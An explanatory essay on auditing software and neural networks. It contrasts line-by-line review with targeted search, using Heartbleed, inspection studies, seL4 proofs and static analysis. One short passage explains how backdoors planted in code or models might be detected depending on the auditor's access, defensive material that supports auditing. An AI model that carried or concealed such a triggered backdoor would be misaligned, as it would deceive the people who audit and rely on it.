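# Exhaustive review and targeted search in the auditing of code and neural networks

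## What is the difference between reading a whole system and searching it for anomalies?

An auditor examines a computer system for faults, and sometimes for signs of tampering. The system may be source code, which consists of instructions written by programmers, or a neural network, whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training. The auditor can go through the whole system part by part, or decide where trouble is likely and look there. For example, in the spring of 2014, people using each approach found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within about two weeks of each other.

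Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found Heartbleed by reading OpenSSL's SSL code "line by line", as he recalled in *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug*. OpenSSL implements SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols that encrypt traffic between a website and its visitors. Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* dates Mehta's discovery to about 21 March and his report to 1 April. Meanwhile, engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, were adding a feature called Safeguard to their testing tool and trying it out on OpenSSL. They found the same flaw at about 9:30 a.m. on 3 April, according to Eronen (2014), who wrote *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* on behalf of Finland's cyber security centre. It was still 2 April in California, which probably explains why some accounts give the earlier date.

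### The missing check

A "heartbeat" is a short message that one end of an encrypted connection sends to check whether the other end is still there. It carries arbitrary content, called the payload, and a number giving the payload's length. The standard that defines heartbeats, *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), requires the receiver to send back an exact copy of the payload and to discard any message whose stated payload length is too large.

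OpenSSL's code left out the second requirement. As Miller, Kupsch and colleagues (2016) explain in *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis*, the code read the stated length from the incoming message, reserved enough memory for a reply of that length, and copied that many bytes into the reply, starting from the beginning of the payload. It never compared the stated length with the actual size of the message. Synopsys' *Diary of a Heartbleed* (2017), a paper from the company that had by then absorbed Codenomicon, gives an example in which a client sends the word "bird" but states its length as 500 characters. The server returns "bird" followed by whatever lies next in its memory. One such request could extract up to 64 kilobytes, according to the advisory that OpenSSL (2014) issued with the fix, and an attacker could keep sending them. Codenomicon's engineers obtained passwords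 and secret keys when they attacked their own servers.

The fix is a single comparison. A heartbeat message uses 1 byte for its type, 2 for the stated payload length and at least 16 for padding. If *L* is the true length of the message and *p* is the stated length of the payload, a valid message satisfies 1 + 2 + *p* + 16 ≤ *L*, and the corrected code discards any message that doesn't. Robin Seggelmann, the standard's first author, also wrote the faulty code, so ignorance of the rule cannot have caused the bug.

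### Why it went unnoticed for two years

Schneier writes that a British consultant examined the change and approved it before release, but that nobody took the time to review the code afterwards. That last claim is hard to verify, because a reader who notices nothing leaves no record. But OpenSSL was certainly understaffed. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, counts one full-time worker on the project at the time.

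People had also searched the code with static analysis tools, which examine code without running it and have long had rules for this kind of fault. To catch Heartbleed, though, a tool had to recognise that the stated length came from an untrusted source and follow it through several layers of indirection to the copying instruction. Coverity, a widely used commercial analyser, listed 151 defects in OpenSSL but missed Heartbleed. In *A New Development for Coverity and Heartbleed*, the computer scientist Regehr reports that the company's chief technology officer told him the path was too complicated for the tool to follow, and that changing the settings did not help. Another vendor, GrammaTech, had an analysis that could follow data in from the network but left it switched off because it ran too slowly. When the company turned it on for the right section of code, it found the fault. Wheeler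 reasonably refuses to count this as a success, since anyone who already knows the right section hardly needs the tool. He did find one exception, a free analyser called CQual++, but the evidence is second-hand. An unnamed person at a government laboratory tried the tool after the announcement and told one of its developers that it had worked.

Fuzzing failed for a different reason. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for failures, usually crashes. Heartbleed only read past the end of a block of memory, which usually does not crash a program, whereas writing past the end often does. The server therefore sent its secrets and kept running. Wheeler reports that in 2015 Hanno Böck found Heartbleed in six hours on ordinary hardware by combining the fuzzer afl with a memory checker that turns every out-of-bounds read into a crash. Both tools existed in early 2014, but afl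 was barely known then and worked poorly with the checker.

Developers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests execute. Full coverage would not have exposed the flaw, because every line of the heartbeat code could run correctly on valid messages even though the length check was missing. Wheeler makes the same point about mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately introduces errors into a program to check whether its tests detect them. The tool could not have altered a length check that did not exist. Wheeler argues that tests with wrong lengths would have exposed the flaw at once, but most test suites consist largely of correct inputs, because those are what ordinary users send.

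### Which parts, and what counts as a problem

These failures differ in kind. For any audit, it helps to ask which units the auditor inspects and what counts as a problem.

The choice of units separates the two approaches. Exhaustive review is the inspection of every unit of a system. In code a unit may be a line or a function; in a network it may be a neuron or a feature, which is a pattern of internal numbers that appears to stand for one recognisable thing. Targeted search is the inspection of selected units only, and a rule, a ranking, a hypothesis or a sign of something unusual does the selecting. (A ranking here is an ordering of units by how likely each is to contain a problem.)

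Two reviews can examine the same units but look for different problems. A test suite with full coverage runs every line of code but reports only wrong answers to the requests in the suite. An ordinary fuzzer and Codenomicon's tool might send the same malformed heartbeat, but the ordinary fuzzer reports a problem only if the program crashes. Codenomicon's engineers had built Safeguard to expose leaks of private data and failures of authentication, so their tool could reveal a leak that the ordinary fuzzer would miss. A claim to have checked everything is therefore incomplete unless the auditor also states what the check was for.

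Neither definition depends on whether a person or a machine does the inspecting. Frama-C, an analyser for C programs, shows how a machine can be exhaustive. It keeps reporting an error until it can prove that certain classes of defect are absent, and for every instruction that copies memory it must prove that both the source and the destination are large enough. Regehr worked out how it would treat the faulty line in OpenSSL. The tool tracks the smallest and largest value each number can take, which for the stated length are 0 and 65,535. The destination would pass because the code reserved enough memory for that length, but the source would fail until someone fixed the bug. Regehr reasoned this out without running the tool, and he expected that preparing OpenSSL for it would take longer than "a week or three". However, a company founded by Frama-C developers had already used it on another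 encryption library, PolarSSL, and promised that the result was free of fifteen classes of weakness, including the over-read behind Heartbleed.

People can do targeted searches just as easily. A programmer commenting under Regehr's post described code that initialised an object by blanking its whole memory, a shortcut that broke when somebody later extended the object. The programmer searched the code base for similar memory operations on whole objects and fixed the remaining problems among the matches, without needing to read the rest of the code.

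Mehta's audit was both an exhaustive review and a targeted search. He read all of OpenSSL's SSL code line by line, but he chose that code because of a signal: flaws had turned up in Apple's SSL code in February and in the GnuTLS library in March, and he sensed that such discoveries were accelerating. His audit was therefore a targeted search within all the software that a Google engineer might have audited that spring. An auditor who claims to have read everything has to specify what "everything" includes.

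### What makes something an anomaly

An anomaly is a part or behaviour of a system that departs from a stated reference, such as a rule, an expected output, an earlier version or the rest of the system. Whether a piece of code is anomalous can depend on which reference is used.

By the written rule, Heartbleed was a plain violation: the standard told the receiver to discard the message and the code answered it. The expected output exposed it as well, since the reply should have been an exact copy of the payload. Antti Karjalainen of Codenomicon told the reporter for Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug* that one response had come back "unusually large", whereupon he and a colleague wrote a second test to confirm that the server was leaking memory. (Synopsys gives the credit for noticing to the tool, and doubts that a person would have spotted the reply among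 hundreds of thousands of lines of test logs. It was selling the tool.)

An earlier version is a weaker reference in this case. Only OpenSSL 1.0.1 and a test release of 1.0.2 contained the flaw, so comparing 1.0.1 with its predecessor would have shown the new heartbeat code along with every other change in the release. The comparison reduces the amount of code to read but does not identify which change is wrong.

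The loosest reference for spotting an anomaly is the rest of the system, and Coverity's engineers used it to detect Heartbleed after the bug was already known. Numbers that arrive over a network often have their bytes in the opposite order from the one the processor uses, so programs swap the bytes. Black Duck's *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis*, an account by Coverity's makers, explains that such swaps are rare enough in ordinary code to be fairly strong evidence that a number came from outside. Once the tool treated byte-swapped numbers as untrusted, it flagged Heartbleed without tracing the convoluted path from the network.

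Image-processing and cryptographic code swap bytes for legitimate reasons, so the swap was not itself the fault, and unusual parts of a system are often harmless. Coverity's engineers therefore added the condition that the swapped number must reach a sensitive place, such as the length of a copy. Even then, the tool flagged a handful of other spots in OpenSSL that the company believed, or at least hoped, were false alarms.

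The bigger problem for anyone who relies on anomalies is that a common fault does not stand out from its surroundings. Suppose a programmer leaves the length check out of all but one of the message handlers in a library. The handler that has the check is then the anomaly. Only an outside reference, such as the published standard, would reveal the fault.

### Recall, precision and triage

Recall and precision measure how well an audit performs. Recall is the share of the real problems in a system that the audit finds, and precision is the share of the audit's reports that turn out to be real problems. The two are easy to confuse, and improving one tends to worsen the other. Regehr points out that it is trivial to write an analyser that catches Heartbleed by reporting an error on every line. Such an analyser would have perfect recall for that flaw, but nobody would use it because its precision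 would be close to zero.

Somebody has to triage the reports, which means checking each one to separate real problems from false ones and judging how serious the real ones are. This can take a lot of work. Another commenter on the same post recalled that 99% of the reports were false in the first run of a data-tracing analysis in a tool called PREfix. That is a precision of 1%, or a hundred reports to check for each real fault, although one of the real faults was in a system-level encryption module and may have justified the effort. Makers of commercial tools tend to accept more missed faults in exchange for fewer false alarms. Miller and colleagues write that static analysers miss things partly because they suppress uncertain results to keep false alarms down. They add that a tool cannot convey how confident it is about a place it did not report, so the user cannot tell a clean line from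 one the tool could not analyse.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, because anyone who completes the triage can calculate it. Calculating recall requires the total number of real problems, which the auditor of a real system does not know. Researchers therefore generally estimate recall on systems where they have planted problems or have a catalogue of known ones.

### What the auditor needs access to

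Some auditors can only send inputs and observe outputs. They can still begin a targeted search from those outputs. Codenomicon's method, for example, needs no source code and works equally well on proprietary software. Exhaustive review is not possible with this access because the auditors cannot see the units they would have to review, and trying every input instead is infeasible even for tiny programs. Wheeler gives the example of a program that adds two 64-bit numbers. It has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a 4 GHz processor taking five cycles for each would need about 1.35 × 10²² years to try them all.

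Other auditors can see the internals. For a program this normally means the source code, though the memory checker Valgrind can watch a program run without it, slowing the program about 25 to 50 times. AddressSanitizer, the checker that Böck used, adds about 73% to the running time but requires the auditor to rebuild the program from source. A neural network's internals are its weights, the numbers set by training that determine what it computes, and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular input. An auditor who has the weights and can run the network can record any activation. An auditor with this access may still not understand the network, because weights come without the names and comments that help people read source code.

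The third kind of access also includes records of how the system was made. These are a program's revision history, or a network's training data, training settings and logs, and saved copies from earlier stages. Neither approach strictly requires these records, but an auditor who wants to use an earlier version as the reference must have one, and can also use the records to trace where a behaviour came from.

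A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in code or in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Wheeler notes that measuring test coverage can occasionally reveal a backdoor in code, because ordinary tests seldom contain the trigger, so the planted lines never run and the tool lists them as untested. A typical dense neural network uses nearly all its weights on every input, so it has no idle section for an auditor to notice. If the attacker planted the behaviour through the training data, an auditor with access to that data may still be able to find the examples that taught it. An auditor who has only the weights must work out the trigger from the network itself, and one who has only the outputs must happen to send the trigger, or something close enough to it to produce a visible effect.

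## How much does line-by-line reading of code find, and what does it cost?

Programmers were routinely reading each other's code decades before Neel Mehta read OpenSSL. The best-known procedure comes from IBM. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Michael Fagan set the readers' roles and reading speeds and required them to keep records, which makes it possible to say how much effort the reading took and what it found.

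### Fagan's inspections

A team normally has four members. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, runs the inspection, and the others are the program's designer, coder and tester. They inspect the code after it compiles cleanly and before anyone tests it. Fagan's teams inspected the design in the same way at an earlier stage.

The full process has five steps:

1. The group meets for an overview of the material. Fagan considers this unnecessary for code.
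2. Each member studies the material alone, at about 125 lines of code an hour. Members also study a ranking of the error types that recent inspections found, and checklists of the clues that give each type away.
3. The team meets and works through the code at about 150 lines an hour. A reader paraphrases it aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once, while the others ask questions. When they recognise an error, the moderator notes its type and severity and the reading continues. Nobody tries to solve the problem in the meeting.
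4. The author fixes the errors.
5. The moderator checks that every fix is in place. If the author had to rework more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan limits sessions to two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that, and allows two a day. His procedure is an exhaustive review, since the team covers every line, but the rankings and checklists also give readers particular kinds of error to look for.

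His most detailed results come from Aetna, an insurance company, where two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements in 1975. Inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing then found another 8 per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use revealed no more, so the inspections had found 82% of the known errors. About half of the errors they caught were faults of logic, and most of those were omissions, like the missing length check in Heartbleed. In one systems programming case, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

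The inspections also seemed to save more time than they took. The Aetna program took 46.5 programmer-days, including the meetings, which was 25% less than the forecast of 62. On part of an IBM operating system, coding productivity rose by 23% even with inspection time included. Fagan attributes these gains to catching errors early, because an error can cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix in the last half of the process as it does near its origin.

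The 82% is an upper limit on recall. Fagan defines the efficiency of an inspection as the errors it finds divided by all the errors present beforehand, but he could count only errors that somebody eventually noticed. If another 20 per thousand statements were still undiscovered after six months, the true figure would be 38 out of 66, or 58%. The saving is also uncertain, because it was calculated against an automated estimate rather than a second team writing the same program without inspections.

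### Reading faster

Inspection covers only 125 to 150 lines an hour, and managers want to know how much they can speed it up. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* gives figures from Cisco, where for ten months 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product before it went into the shared code. They did 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear, which sells the review tool Cisco used, wrote the article.

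Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a review exceeded 200 lines, and the article sets an absolute maximum of 400. They also found fewer when they read faster, and the article recommends reading no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It suggests that anyone who exceeds 1,000 isn't looking at the code. Its third limit, one hour per sitting, follows mainly from the other two, because 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take one hour. The article adds that concentration generally starts to drop after 60 to 90 minutes, somewhat sooner than Fagan's two hours.

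These limits are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Changes were not randomly assigned to fast or slow reviewers. A very large change may contain long stretches of simple or copied code with few defects, so defect density could fall even if reviewers were equally careful. The average review covered 1,280 lines (3.2 million divided by 2,500), more than three times the recommended maximum. Either a few very large reviews pulled up the average, or Cisco's developers often far exceeded the limits.

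A low defect count alone doesn't show whether the code had few defects or the reviewers missed them. In about 15% of the study's reviews, the author had annotated the code for the reviewers beforehand, and those reviews found barely any defects. The authors may have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because many reviewers had argued with the notes or were clearly thinking about other parts of the code. Low counts in large or fast reviews are ambiguous in the same way.

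### Adding readers

Another way to improve a review is to add people. Porter, Siy and colleagues tested this at Lucent Technologies in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997). Developers there were writing a compiler for programmers of a telephone switch, and they examined more than 55,000 new lines of code in 88 inspections over 18 months.

For each inspection, the researchers randomly chose the number of teams (one or two) and the number of reviewers per team (one, two or four). When there were two teams, they also randomly chose whether the code's author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team started. They picked the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. They did not try two teams of four because they considered it too expensive.

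Two reviewers found more defects per thousand lines than one, but four found no more than two. Adding a second team helped only when each team had one person, and splitting the same number of reviewers into two teams made no difference. Making the author repair the code between sessions brought no reliable gain. With teams of two, it also raised the median time from request to final meeting to 20 working days, compared with about 10 for the other arrangements.

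Four reviewers did not find significantly more defects than two, which is odd because the reviewers seldom found the same defects. In both two-person and four-person teams, the median share of defects that more than one member had found in preparation was zero. Porter and colleagues noticed that larger teams dismissed more of their members' reports at the meeting, and suggest that some of those reports may have been correct. The sample was also small, with only 13 inspections by four reviewers and 26 by a single team of two. The researchers had calculated by simulation that even five of each could reveal a fairly small difference, but that depended on how evenly the defects were spread through the code, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for four reviewers.

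The number of defects found seems to have depended more on who read the code than on how the teams were organised. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on the Lucent work and related experiments, describes a statistical model of the 88 inspections. Differences in the code and the reviewers explained about 50% of the variation, while the number and size of the teams and the repairs between sessions explained about 2%.

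Across all the arrangements, the median effort was 22 person-hours per thousand lines and the median yield was 12 defects. Someone also had to triage the many issues recorded at meetings, of which only 18% were true defects, while 60% concerned readability or coding style and 22% led to no change.

### What readers overlook

Security flaws are a harder test, because a vulnerable program may work well for ordinary users. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a doctoral dissertation from Berkeley, describes an experiment in which 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three kinds. One kind let an attacker insert commands into a database query, another let an attacker's script run in someone else's browser, and the third let a malicious site send requests as a logged-in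 user.

None of the 30 reviewers found all seven flaws. Effectiveness was low overall and varied widely between reviewers, and neither experience nor education predicted it. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so choosing the reviewer with the longest list would have caught more real flaws but left more false reports to check.

Nobody found all seven flaws, but that would be likely even if each reviewer had an even chance of finding each flaw. One reviewer's chance of finding the full set would then be 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128, and there would be a 79% chance that none of 30 reviewers managed it. The low average and the wide variation are more worrying, since a client who hires one reviewer can't tell from a CV how many flaws that reviewer is likely to find.

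Reviewers may miss some flaws because of what they think they are supposed to look for. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The instructions did not mention security. Each participant was randomly given one of two versions of the code. One contained a textbook database flaw. The other did not check whether an employee had asked to buy a negative number of holiday days, in which case the system would credit the employee instead of charging them.

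After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Many then found it, so they had evidently known enough to recognise the flaw but had not been looking for it. Sixty participants, or 41%, missed it even after the warning, although they had only 140 lines to search. Participants found the textbook flaw much more easily than the negative-number flaw.

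A second look might have helped even without a warning, but this experiment had no group to test that. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem by randomly assigning 150 participants to different instructions before a single review. Those who were told that the researchers were interested in security were eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities as those who received no special instructions. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code.

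Asking a reader to look for one class of defect may work better than giving them a checklist. *A Family of Empirical Studies* describes experiments in which students and professionals searched requirements documents for defects. Those who followed a procedure for detecting one class of defect found more defects of that class than the other readers did, and just as many of the remaining classes. Readers with a checklist did no better than readers without one. The experiments did not use code, but they suggest that readers can focus on one kind of defect without missing more of the others.

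A reader who isn't looking for anything specific can therefore read every line and still, in effect, check only for the kinds of problem that habitually come to mind. The instructions given to readers are part of the evidence for an auditor's claim that a review was exhaustive.

### Several independent readers

If a single reader has a probability *p* of finding a particular flaw, and *n* readers work independently, the probability that all of them miss it is

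(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.3, five readers miss the flaw 17% of the time and ten miss it 3% of the time. Nine readers are enough for a 95% chance of finding it. The number needed for that chance grows quickly as *p* falls, reaching 59 at *p* = 0.05. Braz and colleagues cite Edmundson, a member of the Berkeley team, for the conclusion that manual review may be impractical because it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability.

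The formula overestimates how many flaws readers find when it uses an average *p* for flaws that differ in difficulty. Suppose half the flaws in a program are easy, with *p* = 0.55, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.05. The average is still 0.3, but ten readers miss 30% of the flaws, not the 3% that the formula gives. They find nearly all the easy ones and miss 60% of the hard ones. The error always goes in this direction, because extra readers who rediscover easy flaws do not make up for the hard flaws that everyone misses.

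Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch flaws they could recognise from a few nearby lines, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size. They were more likely to miss flaws that required them to run the code or understand a larger part of it, such as mistakes in how long a resource stays in use. Developers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a vulnerability.

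Readers may also not be independent, for example because they share the same training or instructions. If nobody has asked them to consider security, adding more readers is an inefficient way to find security flaws. Suppose that an instruction raises *p*, each reader's chance of finding the flaw, from 0.05 to 0.4, an eightfold increase like the one Braz and colleagues observed. One reader with the instruction would have about the same chance of finding the flaw as ten independent readers without it.

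### The price of one pass

A reader who covers 200 lines an hour, which is faster than Fagan's teams but well within the Cisco limits, needs about 2,200 hours to read a program of 442,901 lines once. That would take 55 weeks at eight hours a day, but nobody can read attentively for that long each day. At Fagan's maximum of four hours a day, it takes 554 working days, or more than two years.

This covers only one reader. At the Lucent median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines, reviewing the program would take about 9,700 person-hours. A team of four working at Fagan's speeds, with everyone preparing alone and then attending the meeting, would need about 26,000 person-hours, not counting repairs.

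Companies have spent roughly this much effort on inspection. Porter and colleagues write that a typical release of Lucent's switch software added or changed about half a million lines and could require 1,500 inspections. According to the slides, each inspection took 20 person-hours, so one release could take 30,000. These inspections left out most of the system, because the release built on 5 million existing lines. The developers in the compiler project also followed the usual practice of not inspecting reused code, which left out 10,000 lines from a prototype. Reviewing every change takes much less effort than rereading the whole system, but it relies on earlier reviews having found the faults in the old code.

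### Machine-checked proof

The strictest form of exhaustive review is a proof of functional correctness, a mathematical proof that the code does everything its specification says it should, with a computer checking every step. Frama-C can prove the narrower claim that a program is free of certain classes of defect.

The standard example is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges over the hardware, so a single fault in it can do any amount of damage. A microkernel keeps this part as small as possible. Klein (2009) presented a proof of seL4's functional correctness, which was, to the team's knowledge, the first for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

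A later article, *seL4*, explains why a proof, which has to cover all possible inputs, is stricter than reading or testing every line. In its example, a program divides *x* by *y* if *x* is smaller than *y*, and otherwise divides *y* by *x*. Two tests are enough to run every line and take both branches without an error, but the program still divides by zero when *x* is 0 and *y* is −1. A tester would soon think of that case in one line of code, but not of every such case in thousands of lines.

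The seL4 team wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation should do, then proved that the C code can behave only in ways the specification allows. They devised the proof with the help of a program called Isabelle/HOL, which checked it. If its assumptions hold, the proof rules out whole classes of fault, including reads past the end of a block of memory like the one in Heartbleed.

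Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* reports how much work the group put into verifying its seL4 kernel. In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and none of the assembly. It was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C, and by 2015 new features and further proofs had increased the total to around 500,000. Designing, documenting, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools, and the group thought it could repeat the work in fewer than ten. The team found 16 bugs through testing and student projects before verification of the C code began in earnest, and another 144 during the verification.

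Even at ten person-years for 7,500 lines, a program of 442,901 lines would take about 590 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher, because the effort does not grow in proportion to the code. As the *seL4* article explains, when one part of the kernel relies on a property of shared data, such as a list being intact, the team has to prove that no other part can break that property. The designers also made the kernel easier to verify from the start, for instance by limiting interrupts to a few chosen points, whereas an auditor usually has to work with code that is already written.

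The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel were all correct, and it covered only a single processor. The proof also cannot show that the specification describes what users want. The team does not claim that seL4 is secure for every purpose, since the specification may be too coarse to reveal, for example, some covert ways of passing information between programs.

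In supported configurations, the seL4 proof no longer assumes that the compiler is correct, because an automatic tool checks that the compiled program matches the C code. According to the seL4 project's own website, more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional correctness defects in the verified code, but small ones in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The team still relies on thorough manual review for the cache handling, handwritten assembly and start-up code.

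## How does targeted search decide where to look in code?

OpenMRS, a medical records system used in clinics and hospitals, contains almost 4 million lines of code. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 20,000 hours to read it once. An auditor with less time than that has to choose what to inspect. The auditor may choose code because it matches a pattern known to be dangerous, differs from similar code in the same system, has been faulty before, or visibly goes wrong when it runs.

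Tools that look for patterns or differences usually scan all the source code, but the people who triage the reports see only a small part of the code, so their search is targeted.

### Known patterns

A static analyser converts source code into a tree of its structure, then compares parts of the tree with a list of rules. In the X Window System, which draws the screen on many Unix computers, a programmer meant to call the function geteuid to check whether the user was the administrator, but left out the parentheses. The code instead checked whether the function's address in memory was zero, which it never is, so any local user could gain full control of the machine. The static analyser Coverity caught this with a very simple rule that an engineer had written mainly to get to know the tool (Bessey et al., 2010, *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*).

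Many security flaws only become visible when a tool follows untrusted data from the place where it enters a program to the place where it does damage. This is called taint analysis. Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, describe a checker of this kind for operating systems. An ordinary program can hand the operating system's kernel a memory address, but the kernel must not use that address directly, because a malicious one could crash the machine or give an attacker control of it. The kernel has special copying routines for such addresses. The checker works in three steps:

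1. It marks an address as untrusted if the code passes it to one of the special routines, since the programmer evidently thought it came from a user.
2. It lists every function that passes an address it receives to a special routine, and every function that uses one directly. Both lists include functions that do so through other functions they call.
3. It goes through the code again and reports any marked address that is used directly or passed to a function on the second list.

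In one Linux network driver, the programmer copied the user's data to a safe place but then passed on the original address instead of the copy's. The next function passed that address to a text-copying routine, which read from it directly. The checker found 35 such security holes in Linux and OpenBSD.

An analyser of this kind misses a flaw if nobody has written a rule for it, if the source or the dangerous operation is missing from its lists, or if it loses track of the data between the two, as Coverity did with Heartbleed. It may also be unable to parse the code. Bessey and colleagues found that customers' compilers accepted many constructs that were not legal C, and one illegal line in a widely shared file could stop the tool from analysing any file that included it.

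Coverity's makers also accepted missing some bugs to keep false alarms down, as makers of commercial tools tend to do. Their tool skipped code that was hard to analyse or led to many false reports, including whole files in extreme cases. Bessey and colleagues explain that once more than about 30% of reports are false, users start to ignore the tool and dismiss complicated but genuine reports as false, which lowers their trust further. The company aimed to keep false reports below 20% in its established checkers, and the first few reports mattered most.

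Customers also had to understand the reports. One programmer insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one place past the end of an array, which it does not. For many years, Coverity left out checks for errors in concurrent code, where several parts of a program run at once, because these errors were too difficult to explain to many users, though not too difficult to find. A company's measured false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on who judges the reports.

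A research group can tolerate more false reports than a commercial vendor. On Linux 2.4.1, the checker for untrusted addresses found 12 real errors and gave 16 false reports, a precision of 43%. Engler and colleagues thought that errors this serious would have justified many more false reports. They triaged the reports themselves, whereas Coverity had to persuade thousands of programmers to do it. An auditor who buys a commercial analyser gets settings chosen for those programmers, and may want to turn on any checks the vendor has switched off.

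### Departures from common practice

Somebody has to write the rules for a pattern search, but large systems have many rules that nobody has written down. Engler and colleagues try to infer these unwritten rules from the code.

A contradiction between two pieces of code is enough to show that something is wrong. One Linux driver checked whether a pointer was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing. If the pointer was null, the driver tried to read data through it for an error message, which would crash the kernel. Searches for this and two related contradictions found 205 faults in Linux 2.4.7, with 40 false reports.

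In other cases the tool has to count. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at the same time. Code that takes a lock should normally release it afterwards, because otherwise everything else that needs the lock may wait forever. A tool that knows nothing about locks can still notice that one function nearly always follows another. It provisionally treats every plausible pair of functions as a rule, counts how often the code follows each rule, and ranks the exceptions by

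z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where *n* is the number of cases, *e* is the number that follow the rule, and *p*₀ is the share expected to follow it, which Engler and colleagues usually set at 0.9.

Suppose the code takes a lock on 100 paths and releases it on 99 of them. The numerator is 0.99 − 0.9 = 0.09 and the denominator is √(0.09/100) = 0.03, so *z* is 3. The score rises with the number of cases as well as with the share that follow the rule:

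| Paths that release the lock | z |
|---|---|
| 999 of 1,000 | 10.4 |
| 99 of 100 | 3.0 |
| 95 of 100 | 1.7 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.7 |
| 90 of 100 | 0 |
| 50 of 100 | −13.3 |
| 0 of 100 | −30 |

The auditor starts with the exceptions to the highest-scoring rules and stops when too many of the reports are false. In Linux 2.4.1, the search for missing second steps, such as locks that were never released, found 23 errors with 11 false reports. The tool helped the search somewhat by giving extra weight to functions whose names contained words such as "lock" and "release".

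The method can find violations of rules that the auditor did not know about. The group used it to look for code that failed to check whether a function had returned a null pointer. Of the 154 errors it found in Linux 2.4.1, 102 involved functions that the researchers had not known could return null, so a search based on their existing list would have missed them.

However, the score falls as a mistake becomes more common. Engler and colleagues found a sound driver that took the kernel's main lock and failed to release it when an error made it stop early. Developers had copied the same mistake into four other drivers. If those were the only five failures in 100 cases, *z* would be 1.7, compared with 3 for a single failure. With ten failures it would be 0, and the reports would probably be too far down the list for anyone to read. If nobody ever released the lock, there would be no examples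 from which to infer the rule.

In their example of a variable that may or may not need a lock, the researchers say they would usually discard a rule that the code breaks more often than it follows. They argue that programmers are usually right, and that if they aren't, there are bigger problems than a few such bugs. This is reasonable for a kernel with thousands of contributors, but less so for a program written by one person, who may have made the same mistake every time, or one mostly copied from a faulty example. The method also works poorly for rare operations. If the code takes a lock only twice and releases it once, *z* is −1.9, even though half the cases are wrong.

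### Past faults

An auditor can also look where earlier faults turned up. In *Quantitative Analysis of Faults and Failures in a Complex Software System*, Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) studied two releases of a telecommunications switching system and found that about 20% of the modules contained roughly 60% of the faults detected in testing before release. In *Predicting the Location and Number of Faults in Large Software Systems*, Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell (2005) used each file's code and its history of faults and changes to predict how many faults it would have in the next release. In two industrial systems, with 17 and 9 releases, the 20% of files with the highest predictions contained between 71% and 92% of the faults later detected in each release, and 83% on average.

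The files at the top of the ranking tend to be long, so reading the top 20% of files usually takes more than 20% of the work. A much simpler ranking, based essentially on length, picked out files with 73% of the faults in one system and 74% in the other. Suppose the top 20% of files contain half the code. Reading them would find 83% of the faults for 50% of the effort, or about 1.7 times as many faults per line as reading files at random. If all files were the same length, it would be more than four times as many. Ostrand and his co-authors also ranked files by predicted faults per line. The top 20% then contained only 62% of the faults but also much less of the code, so this ranking is probably better for an auditor whose effort depends on the number of lines read.

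Fenton and Ohlsson found that the size of modules did not account for the concentration of faults in their system. They also found that the modules with the most faults before release were among those with the fewest afterwards, and vice versa. Testers may have worked hardest on the modules where they found many faults, and so left fewer behind. An auditor who looked for the remaining faults where testing had found the most would have searched the wrong modules.

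Fault records depend on where people have looked, so a file may have a clean history only because it has had little attention. Chou, Yang and colleagues reduced this problem in *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* by running the same static analysis over the entire source code of the Linux and OpenBSD kernels. However, their approach covered a narrower range of errors than studies based on testing and bug reports can.

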